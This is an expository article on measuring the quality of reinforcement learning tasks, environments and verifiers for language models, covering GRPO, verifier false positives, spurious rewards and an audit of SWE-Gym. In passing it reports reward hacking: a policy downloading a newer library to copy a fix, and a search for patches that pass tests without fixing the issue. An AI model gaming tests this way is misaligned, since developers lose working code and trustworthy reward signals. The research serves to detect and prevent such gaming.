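# Measuring the quality of reinforcement learning tasks and environments apart from the trained model's performance

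## What does it mean to evaluate training experience rather than the trained model?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-graded behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use this method most readily on tasks whose results software can check, such as math problems with known answers, programming tasks with test suites, and office and web tasks inside simulated applications. They usually judge the outcome by testing the finished model on problems not used in training.

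A test of the trained model gives little direct information about the material it learned from. Researchers can also evaluate that material by checking whether the tasks made sense and had solutions, whether the grades were right, how wide a range the tasks covered, and whether the model could learn anything from them at its stage of training. The model in training is called the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. Its experience stream consists of the tasks, the environment's responses, the policy's own attempts and the scores of those attempts.

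Supplying reinforcement learning tasks and environments has become an industry. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data company, involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. More recently, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* put American vendors' data sales to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars, including an unspecified amount for training environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. None of these figures measures what laboratories actually spent on environments, but they all suggest that the industry is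 growing.

### One training step

In an old version of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing plots, clearing one plot that shared its axes with another brought back tick marks and labels that the user had hidden. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training its MiMo models, lists fixing this bug among its coding tasks.

A training step on such a task begins when the training program draws it from the curriculum, the distribution of tasks that the policy receives. The program sets up an isolated copy of the Matplotlib source code as it was before the fix. The policy reads the bug description, then lists files, opens one, edits a method, and runs a script. After each action, the environment returns what a real machine would, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and the policy uses it to choose the next action. The rollout, which is one complete attempt at one task, ends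 when the policy submits its changes.

The verifier then scores the rollout. A verifier can be a program, a test suite or a model. For this kind of task, it is a test suite with two parts. Some tests fail on the faulty code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the repair, to check that it hasn't broken something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

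The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and its attempts differ because it samples its outputs at random. Xiaomi used 16 attempts (rollouts) per task and 1,568 tasks per step, so each update drew on about 25,000 attempts, or 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). For the larger of the two models, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, grading for 12.7%, and weight updates for the rest.

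A training step can finish with normal metrics and still teach the wrong thing. In one rollout on the Matplotlib task, the policy downloaded a newer version of the library and read the fix in its source code. A test suite cannot distinguish a copied fix from one the policy worked out, so both would earn the same reward.

### From scores to an update

To turn scores into an update, Xiaomi used a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In the standard version the advantage of an attempt is

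advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the update raises the probability of the outputs in an attempt in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it where the advantage is negative. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the Matplotlib repair pass. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58, so the policy moves toward what the four did and away from what the twelve did.

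Now suppose that all 16 pass. Every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the bare formula would give zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and every advantage is then exactly zero. The same happens when all 16 fail. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the group contributes nothing, however much compute it took to generate. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which can still move the weights, but it carries no information about which attempts were better.

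This kind of training learns only from gradient-carrying groups, which are groups of attempts whose rewards differ. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a sampler that filters out all-pass and all-fail groups before each update. Whether a group carries a gradient depends on the verifier as well as the policy. For some coding tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by a model's ratings of the solution and of how the policy had worked, so sixteen passing attempts could receive sixteen different rewards. The value of this extra signal depends on the quality of the ratings.

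Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When 8 of 16 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1. When only one passes, its advantage is 3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16. This is useful when the task is hard and well tested, since a rare success is worth reinforcing. But if the verifier accepted that one attempt by mistake, a wrong solution gets the same maximum advantage.

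### Three properties of training experience

Whether an experience stream is worth training on depends on its validity, diversity and informativeness, and a stream can lack any one of these while having the other two. Validity means that tasks are well-posed and solvable, rewards match correctness, and the environment behaves like the system it represents. Diversity is the number of different skills or situations that the tasks exercise, within a batch and over the whole run. Informativeness is how much the current policy can learn from the tasks it receives.

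The first consideration is validity. Suppose the tests for the Matplotlib repair also check for a new helper method with a particular name, which the bug description never mentions. No other task in the pool resembles this one, and about half the attempts happen to pick the right name, so the group produces a strong gradient, but the policy learns to guess a name. The solve rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is 50% according to the verifier, while a programmer who read the submitted changes might put it at 90%. A solve rate therefore means little unless we know who or what judged success.

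Diversity is a property of a collection of tasks, so inspecting a single task can't measure it. If a task writer reissues the same bug in forty versions, with different method names and kinds of plot, each version may have a clear description and accurate tests, and the policy may solve each about half the time. Any one of them is a good task, but the fortieth adds very little to the other thirty-nine. Broad labels aren't enough to measure diversity either. Xiaomi reports that its training mix is 68% coding, with the rest divided among tool use, visual design, cybersecurity and long-context following, but the coding share could cover hundreds of skills or a handful.

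A task's informativeness depends on the current policy. Suppose a pool of Python tasks also includes one task to fix a memory fault in the library's C++ code. The description is exact and the tests are correct, but the policy fails all 16 attempts. The task is valid and adds variety, but it contributes nothing to this update. Several hundred steps later, it may be among the most useful in the pool. With pass-or-fail rewards, the variance within a group of attempts is p(1−p), where p is the fraction of attempts the verifier passes. This variance, called the learnability score, is highest when half the attempts pass and zero when all or none do.

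Evaluating experience apart from the trained model's performance can still involve running a model, because a task is informative only relative to a particular policy. A solve rate on a training task measures how the task suits the policy at that moment, while a benchmark score measures what the policy can do after training.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) applied two of these tests in sequence to a pool of 14,399 environments for agents that work through a command line. The first filter removed environments that GPT-5.4, judging against written criteria, marked as flawed. The second removed sound environments that a capable reference agent could not solve within its budget. The surviving set is called RIVER-TMax-3.5K, and if the name refers to its size, about a quarter of the pool remained. The second filter only approximates informativeness, because the same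 environments may be easier or harder for the policy being trained than for the reference agent. A task that the reference agent never solves may also be impossible for a reason that the judge missed.

Neither filter compares the environments with one another. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) finds the same gap in the wider literature, where sandbox runs, unit tests and replayed expert solutions mainly establish whether a single environment is valid, not whether the pool makes a good training distribution. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different list of criteria (correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity) and judge that only correctness has well-established evaluation methods. Correctness and fidelity fall under validity as defined above. Complexity is a poor substitute for informativeness,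 since a complex task can be trivial for one policy and far too hard for another.

*LegoEnv* (2026) shows that a gap in coverage can harm a model even when the individual tasks have passed their checks. Every request in its generated environments required the model to change something, so the training never rewarded declining to act. No check on a single environment would have found this gap. After supervised training on successful attempts, two of the weaker models lost five to eight points on a benchmark category that tests whether a model refrains from acting when no available tool fits the request.

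### Policy capability, feedback fidelity and experience quality

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, propose evaluating three things separately. Policy capability is whether the policy solves the intended problems under a standard held out from training. Feedback fidelity is whether the training signal rewards the behavior it is meant to promote. Checking this requires testing the reward mechanism itself. Experience quality is whether the tasks and environments "remain valid, diverse, and informative".

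Yang and colleagues argue for the separation because a good result on one object does not establish the others. They give two hypothetical examples: a method could raise scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while training on a poorly calibrated reward, or improve on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while generating a narrower and narrower range of tasks. *LegoEnv* reports a related divergence that was measured. In a GRPO run on 1,516 environments, the pass rate on evaluation tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then stayed in that range, while the training reward kept rising. The environments had passed basic checks that a reference solution earned the reward and that doing nothing did not. Someone who saw only the reward curve would have concluded that the policy was still improving. The pass rate showed that improvement had stopped,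 but could not alone explain why.

The one difference from Yang and colleagues' boundaries is that the experience stream defined above includes the verifier's scores, whereas they list feedback separately. The policy learns from a task and its score together, so a wrong score corrupts what it learns just as a wrong task description does. Validity, as used here, therefore includes much of what they call feedback fidelity. Their finer division is more useful for diagnosing whether the task or the verifier is at fault.

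Training a model and checking its benchmark score is an expensive way to find faulty tasks, even if one reasonably considers that score the only measurement that matters because, as ChinaTalk holds, an environment's value lies in its ability to improve a model. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computation on each one. Finding a fault by training on a task can therefore cost more than the task did. The score is also hard to trace back to its causes, because it combines the effects of the starting model, the training method, the amount of computation and thousands of tasks.

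The objection still has some force. Direct measurements can rule out particular faults before and during training, but a pool of tasks can pass every direct check and fail to improve the model. Yang and colleagues themselves include transfer to public benchmarks among their measures of a generated environment.

### Tasks, environments and verifiers generated during training

If a human-written set of tasks stays fixed, an audit of its validity holds throughout training. A reviewer who checks the Matplotlib tests before training knows that the same tests will be used at step 500. The tasks' correctness won't change as the policy improves, although how informative they are will.

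Many recent systems give up this stability to escape the limits of human task writing. In some, a model called the proposer writes tasks for another model or role, the solver, to attempt. In others, a language model simulates the environment by generating the response to each action. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes that the second approach assumes language models can do this accurately, an assumption that had received little scrutiny. If they can't, the agent trains on corrupted rewards. For example, a simulated file system that reports a successful save when nothing was saved would teach the agent to skip checking whether its saves worked.

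Generating tasks during training also creates a feedback loop, because an error in one batch of tasks alters the policy, which then influences the next batch. Yang and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. The proposer may drift toward trivial or impossible tasks, which makes rewards within each group nearly constant, so the advantages vanish. The tasks may concentrate on what the policy already does well. The generator and the grader may also converge on conventions that are mutually consistent but wrong by any outside standard.

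That last failure is the hardest to detect from inside the training loop, because the tests run, the policy solves about half the tasks, most groups provide a gradient and the reward rises. Detecting it requires an independent check, meaning a test, judge, task set or human review that isn't used in training. Yang and colleagues call for more such evidence as more of the loop is automated, but they concede that verifying a generated simulator or test suite may require much of the human supervision that generating it was supposed to save.

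## Why can training reward rise when the model has not improved?

Training reward is the easiest number to watch during a run because the training program already computes it. It measures how often one verifier accepted the policy's attempts at the tasks the curriculum supplied. If the tasks get easier or the verifier gets more lenient, training reward goes up even if the policy has not improved.

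### The terms of average reward

With pass-or-fail scoring, the expected reward is a sum over all tasks in the stream:

average reward = Σ (task's share of the stream × chance that the verifier accepts an attempt at it)

The shares describe the curriculum. The chance of acceptance depends on the policy, the environment and the verifier together. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give a formula that separates out the verifier's part. Let p be the true solve rate on a task according to an independent check. Let FP be the fraction of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and FN the fraction of correct attempts that it rejects. If those error rates don't depend on anything else about the attempt, then

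chance of acceptance = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

An exact verifier makes no errors, so the chance that it accepts an attempt is p, the chance that the attempt is correct. The environment affects acceptance by changing p. For example, if a coding agent gets twice as many actions per attempt, it may finish repairs that it used to abandon, which raises p without any change to the model's weights.

A reward chart can look like a successful training run even when the policy's weights never change. Suppose a fixed policy solves easy tasks 80% of the time and hard tasks 20% of the time. With an even mix of the two and a verifier that makes no mistakes, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the curriculum moves to 90% easy tasks, the reward rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With this mix, 26% of attempts are wrong. If the verifier then begins to accept 30% of wrong answers, another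 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.078 of all attempts pass, and the reward reaches about 0.82.

How much of this rise is due to the task mix and how much to the verifier depends on which changed first. Here the mix changed first and added 0.24, and the looser verifier then added 0.08. Had the verifier loosened first, while half the tasks were hard, it would have added 0.15 and the change of mix only 0.17, because a lenient verifier inflates reward more when the policy fails more often. To separate the causes, a team has to vary them one at a time, for example by rescoring saved checkpoints with the old tasks and the old verifier.

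It is just as easy to mistake a flat reward curve for a lack of improvement. Suppose the policy improves to 95% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, while the curriculum shifts to 90% hard tasks. With an exact verifier, the reward is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50, the same as at the start. A curriculum that always picks tasks the policy solves about half the time will produce a flat curve by design.

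| Situation | Share of easy tasks | Acceptance, easy | Acceptance, hard | Training reward | True solve rate on a fixed even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easier mix | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Easier mix, lenient verifier | 90% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Better policy, harder mix | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The shares can also change automatically. A sampler like Xiaomi's removes each task from the update once the policy has mastered it. If the program averages reward only over the remaining groups, the average excludes every mastered task.

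### Curricula that change the reward

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) measured how much prompt difficulty alone can change a success rate. They started with 147 competition math problems on which Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, had failed all of 64 attempts. A stronger model wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem, and the researchers put some or all of the steps into the prompt as a hint. With its weights unchanged, the small model found a correct answer within eight attempts on 2.2% of the problems with no hint, 34.0% with a quarter of the steps, and 85.4% with all of them.

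Zhu and Han then compared four training methods. Ordinary GRPO trained on 2,000 problems without hints, while the other three trained on 128 of the hardest problems and used hints in different ways. AdaBack, one of those three, searches for the amount of help at which the policy starts to succeed. By the end of training, about 40% of its prompts had no hint. Zhu and Han's own method lowers the maximum hint after each success and never raises it, and about 60% of its prompts ended up without hints. Two equally able policies would therefore earn different rewards under the two schedules. Zhu and Han warn that training reward isn't directly comparable across the methods, and they tested all four on 200 separate problems without hints, where the methods finished at broadly similar levels.

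Their analysis also explains why a rising reward within one of these runs is weak evidence that the model has improved. To first order, the effect of an update on unaided performance has two parts. The part from prompts without hints helps on average, provided those problems are a fair sample of the test problems. The part from prompts with hints can help or hurt, because the policy may learn to solve the problem or may only learn to continue someone else's solution.

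In the second case the tasks got easier by accident. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot in four stages, with a curriculum that raised the walking speed and the roughness of the ground as the policy improved. The saved checkpoints contained the network's weights but not the curriculum level, which the simulator stored separately. When the next stage began, the speed setting fell from 1.7 to 1.0 meters per second and the terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5. The speed setting stayed at 1.0 for 2,000 iterations.

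The robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 0.717 at the end of the second stage, which introduced the speed curriculum, to 0.758 at the end of the third. Slower commands and smoother ground could explain the whole gain, or the policy may also have improved. Bora cautions that the stage averages come from different distributions of tasks, and recommends saving the curriculum level with the weights and comparing stages on a fixed set of tests.

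Watching the curriculum level instead of the reward doesn't solve the problem. When the robot was learning to lift a leg, the curriculum increased the required movement each time the tracking error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The error passed this test all seven times. It averaged 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees). The average stayed low because the other joints had little to do. These results come from one simulated robot and a single training run, so they show that such faults happen but not how common they are.

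### A verifier that inflates the reward

In a preregistered experiment reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) isolated the verifier's contribution by training the same small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks with two different test suites. The original suite had about three tests per task, and the replacement had about a hundred. Everything else was identical, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. The smaller suite inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two groups of models finished 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger suite.

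The false positives in this experiment were present from the first steps and did not become more common, so they raised the whole reward curve without changing its slope. Each run's curve therefore showed roughly the right trend, but choosing between the two runs by reward would have meant picking the wrong one.

The verifier itself can also make training reward rise. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the reward measured agreement with the policy's own most common answer. The accuracy of the attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while training reward rose. A policy can increase this reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

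### Is held-out performance all that matters?

One could reasonably argue that a misleading training reward doesn't matter as long as the team tests the model on problems it didn't train on. A held-out test fixes the mix of tasks, the environment and the verifier, so a change in score must come from a change in the policy. It is the right measure of capability, and every diagnosis above relies on some version of it. If a fault in the training stream never affects any held-out score, it may not be worth fixing. Zhang's experiment gives this view some support, since the leaky tests did no measurable harm on average, at least for small models over 400 steps.

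But broad held-out evidence tends to arrive late. Zhu and Han ran their 200-problem test every ten steps, but their comparison on nine benchmarks used the models at the end of training, after about 90 hours on eight GPUs for the larger model. The 200-problem test missed most of the difference between their method and ordinary GRPO. On it, GRPO scored 68.6% and their method 68.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Across all nine benchmarks, their method averaged 47.3% and GRPO 44.3%. The gap was wider still on 90 problems from the AIME, an American math competition, where their method solved 70.0% and GRPO 60.0% when given 256 attempts at each problem.

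A held-out test can also miss damage in areas it doesn't cover. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with uncorrected verifier errors lowered a Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions outside the training task, from 73.9 to 43.9. Averages can also hide losses within a single benchmark. In another study they review, three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, yet their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

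A fault may be present even if the held-out score doesn't fall, and a fall gives little indication of where the fault lies. Zhang's 0.20-point gap would not have led anyone to the leaky tests, but an audit before training found them. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and looked for those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more such solutions gave more false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

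The evaluation can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. To test the robot's balance, Bora pushed many simulated copies at once. All the copies had restarted together, so every push landed at the same point in the stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 meters per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 meters per second knocked over only 50%. Adding robots would have made the wrong answer more precise. Once Bora randomized the timing, the share of robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push.

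### Random rewards and rising scores

In the best-known example of a misleading held-out gain, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

A random verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so FP + FN = 1 and the factor that multiplies p in the formula above is zero. Expected reward therefore stays the same however much the policy improves. In theory, the policy should also learn nothing, because the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the benchmark score rose by more than 20 points.

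Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 2% can then rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore limits rare outputs more than common ones, so even random updates can make a model's common outputs more common. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote out its reasoning as Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and those answers were more often correct. After training on spurious rewards, it did so in over 90%. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models often did not improve with the same training.

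Later work disputes both the cause and the size of the effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains, and random rewards made training unstable. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

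The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies. An understated starting score makes any gain look larger. Wu and colleagues found one cause of understatement, the official chat format, which substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format and recovering the accuracy it already had without that format.

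Contamination can't explain all of these gains, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on synthetic problems that no model could have memorized. The paper compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on a curated, more task-focused mixture of text. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the attempts, the later one improved by 4.5 points on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier one improved by 0.6 points, and none of its runs finished above 9.5%.

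The difference must therefore come from the starting model, not the rewards. The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and a still later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. These are the best results from many runs, and the reported averages are much lower. The conflict with Wu and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears, since "unstable" also describes a method that usually does little but occasionally adds 60 points.

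Two other replies address the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen and seems to depend on how well the model already suits the task. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

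Whichever explanation is right, a rise in a held-out score shows that the policy changed, but not that correct rewards caused the change or that the model acquired a new skill. The published conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and training a comparison model on spurious rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

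## Do the tests reward correct solutions and only those?

In mathematics, a correct reward is fairly easy to define because a problem usually has one answer that a program can check for. But two programmers can fix the same software bug with different code. The tests should accept both fixes and reject any patch (a set of changes to the code) that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else.

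Most repair tasks come from GitHub. Each one pairs a bug report, called an issue, with the project's code at the time. The developers' fix becomes the reference fix, and the tests they submitted with it become the hidden tests that determine the reward. Before adding a task, the collection's builders check that the original code fails these tests and that the reference fix passes them.

This check catches broken installations and tests that pass whatever the code does. However, it runs the tests on only two versions of the program, while a policy in training submits many others. It shows that a solver can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch earns it or that every wrong patch fails.

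*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect both false negatives and false positives. Developers write these tests when they already have the fix, usually to stop the bug from coming back rather than to judge other solutions. In a task from DVC, a tool for tracking versions of data, a test depends on a private method and a private flag that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch without them fails, which is a false negative. In a task from the pandas data library, a patch passes every test although it ignores one of the function's options, which is a false positive.

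### Auditing SWE-Gym one assertion at a time

Both tasks belong to SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym by examining each assertion, which is a single check inside a test, such as a line requiring a function to return 3.

To find false negatives, two models (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) read every assertion in the tests that the reference fix was supposed to turn from failing to passing. They also saw the issue, the reference fix and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task. The audit cleared an assertion if neither model flagged it as one that could reject a correct patch.

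If either model had doubts, coding agents built on both models wrote alternative fixes. Each alternative followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the detail in doubt, and the agent ran the tests on it. The audit recorded an error only if an alternative failed the tests and the agent that wrote it still considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The models reviewed and debated each other's patches on 374 tasks, mostly because their ratings conflicted or were uncertain, and this cleared 171 of those tasks.

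Of the 2,001 tasks that received a verdict, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these tasks involved behavior that the issue didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Where they could, Zhang and colleagues repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to the issue without changing the tests. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the follow-up checks, and the team removed the other tasks. The successful repairs also support the original verdicts. The untrained model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts after a task was repaired, and on one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. On unchanged tasks that the team measured twice, the average stayed the same.

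False positives need a different method because the tests can't distinguish a wrong patch that passes from a right one. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct passing patches that the untrained model had written for audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models labeled it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something that used to work. The script had to produce the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch.

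By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were false positives. Another 37.3% were undetermined because the two models did not both call them correct. The rule misses patches that fix only part of the bug, since the original code and the reference fix behave differently on the part left unfixed.

### Tasks that the model never solves

The audit's most useful finding for anyone choosing training tasks is that most of the tasks the untrained model never solved had faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues had this model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 512 sampled tasks eight times, with the original issues and tests. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes and that the audit could not repair, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved at least once but not always.

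This contrast doesn't depend much on who makes the judgment. It is 68% against 13% when only the verdicts that both models upheld are counted, and 61% against 21% in the larger pool that the sample came from, using task labels that human annotators made for an earlier project.

A pass count of zero out of eight is still a rough measure, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail eight straight attempts about 43% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the never-solved tasks in the larger pool 16 more attempts with a bigger budget. Of the tasks that still went unsolved, 79% had flawed tests, compared with 34% of those the model eventually solved.

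In this sample, the policy usually did not catch up to tasks with a zero solve rate, which weakens the case for keeping such tasks for later. During training, attempts at the flawed never-solved tasks earned a reward 0.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for never-solved tasks that had passed the audit.

False positives, by contrast, made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, so the solve rate gives little help in finding them.

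### Which errors reach the update

When GRPO uses pass-or-fail rewards, a flawed test affects the update only if attempts in the same group receive different rewards. Zhang and colleagues traced the flawed tasks in the original sample through three training runs, which produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts. In 2,365 of these groups, the rewards differed and so produced a gradient.

The model never solved 57 of the tasks with flawed tests. These tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the gradient-carrying ones, so they used computation but contributed almost nothing to the policy's training. The 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm, because they supplied 19.5% of the gradient-carrying groups, or 12.2% counting only verdicts that both models upheld.

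In one of these tasks, the policy must mark a pandas feature as deprecated. The issue doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only because they worded it differently. The update made the two passing attempts more likely and those four less likely, so it trained the policy to guess or recall the developers' sentence.

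Most failures on flawed tasks had causes other than the faulty assertions, though. Zhang and colleagues reran the tests without those assertions on 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks where this was technically possible, and about 30% of the previously unrewarded attempts passed. Of the 49 gradient-carrying groups on those tasks, 26 contained at least one of these newly passing attempts.

Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. In this sample, that filter would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups from flawed tasks. A sampler that discards all-pass and all-fail groups has the same weakness, because both methods check only whether rewards vary, not whether the variation reflects correctness.

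### Training on audited tasks

To find out whether the audit improves training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. The original set was the sample described above. The audited set came from tasks that survived the audit, and it closely matched the original set's mix of difficulty. The filtered set was the original set with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced by tasks the model sometimes solved. The hardened set was the audited set with new tests added to prevent false positives.

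They trained on each set three times, with different random seeds, for 80 steps. Each step used 16 tasks, with eight attempts per task. They then tested the models on two benchmarks that shared no code projects with the training tasks. One was 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs that human annotators had screened. The other was a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages.

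| Training set | Gradient-carrying groups | Training reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 61.6% | 52.1% | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 points |
| Filtered | 70.8% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 points |
| Audited | 65.9% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 points |
| Hardened | not reported | lower than audited | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 points |

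Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original set. The comparison used only three seeds, and on each benchmark the best original run beat the worst audited run. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run.

The filtered set had the highest training reward and the largest share of groups that produced a gradient, but its average gain was no better than the original set's. This result depends on one filtered run, which fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more certain, because it remains at least 1.6 points whichever run is left out.

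The quality of the gradient-carrying groups is a better explanation for the benefit of auditing than their number, since the filtered set had the most. In both the original and filtered sets, about a fifth of these groups came from tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. The audited set also kept hard tasks that the policy could learn to solve. Its never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set and none in the filtered set. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing bad groups from the effect of keeping good hard ones.

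On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the models trained on the two sets stayed close through step 40. By step 80, the average with the original set had fallen to 48.0% from its peak of 52.5% at step 30, while the average with the audited set finished at 53.0%. The benchmark scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint on the development tasks, so they leave out most of the original set's late decline.

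The result is stronger evidence for removing flawed tasks than for repairing them, because only 42 tasks in the audited set had a rewritten issue. The original set was also cleaner than a typical pool, because Zhang and colleagues had already excluded unusable tasks and vague issues and had limited never-solved tasks to 15%, compared with 54% in its source pool.

*Arctic-SWE* reports a larger curation experiment, which started with 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the standard check. A model with access to the reference fix and the tests wrote patches that deliberately differed from that fix, ran them, and accepted 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues it rewrote to state what the tests required. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the accepted tasks outperformed a model trained on 7,500 rejected tasks at all five checkpoints compared. This comparison probably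 overstates what filtering would gain in practice, because an unfiltered pool would contain both kinds of task.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

The SWE-Gym audit examined patches that a model wrote while trying to solve the task. A search for wrong patches instead tests whether a policy that looked for a way to pass without solving the issue could find one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) ran such a search on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

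A model saw the issue, the main tests and part of the reference fix, and tried to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the promising patches and compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first by its text and then by its behavior on 6 to 12 inputs. The comparison changed the result because, on three of the 14 tasks where the first search model got a patch to pass, the only passing patches were the reference fix described differently.

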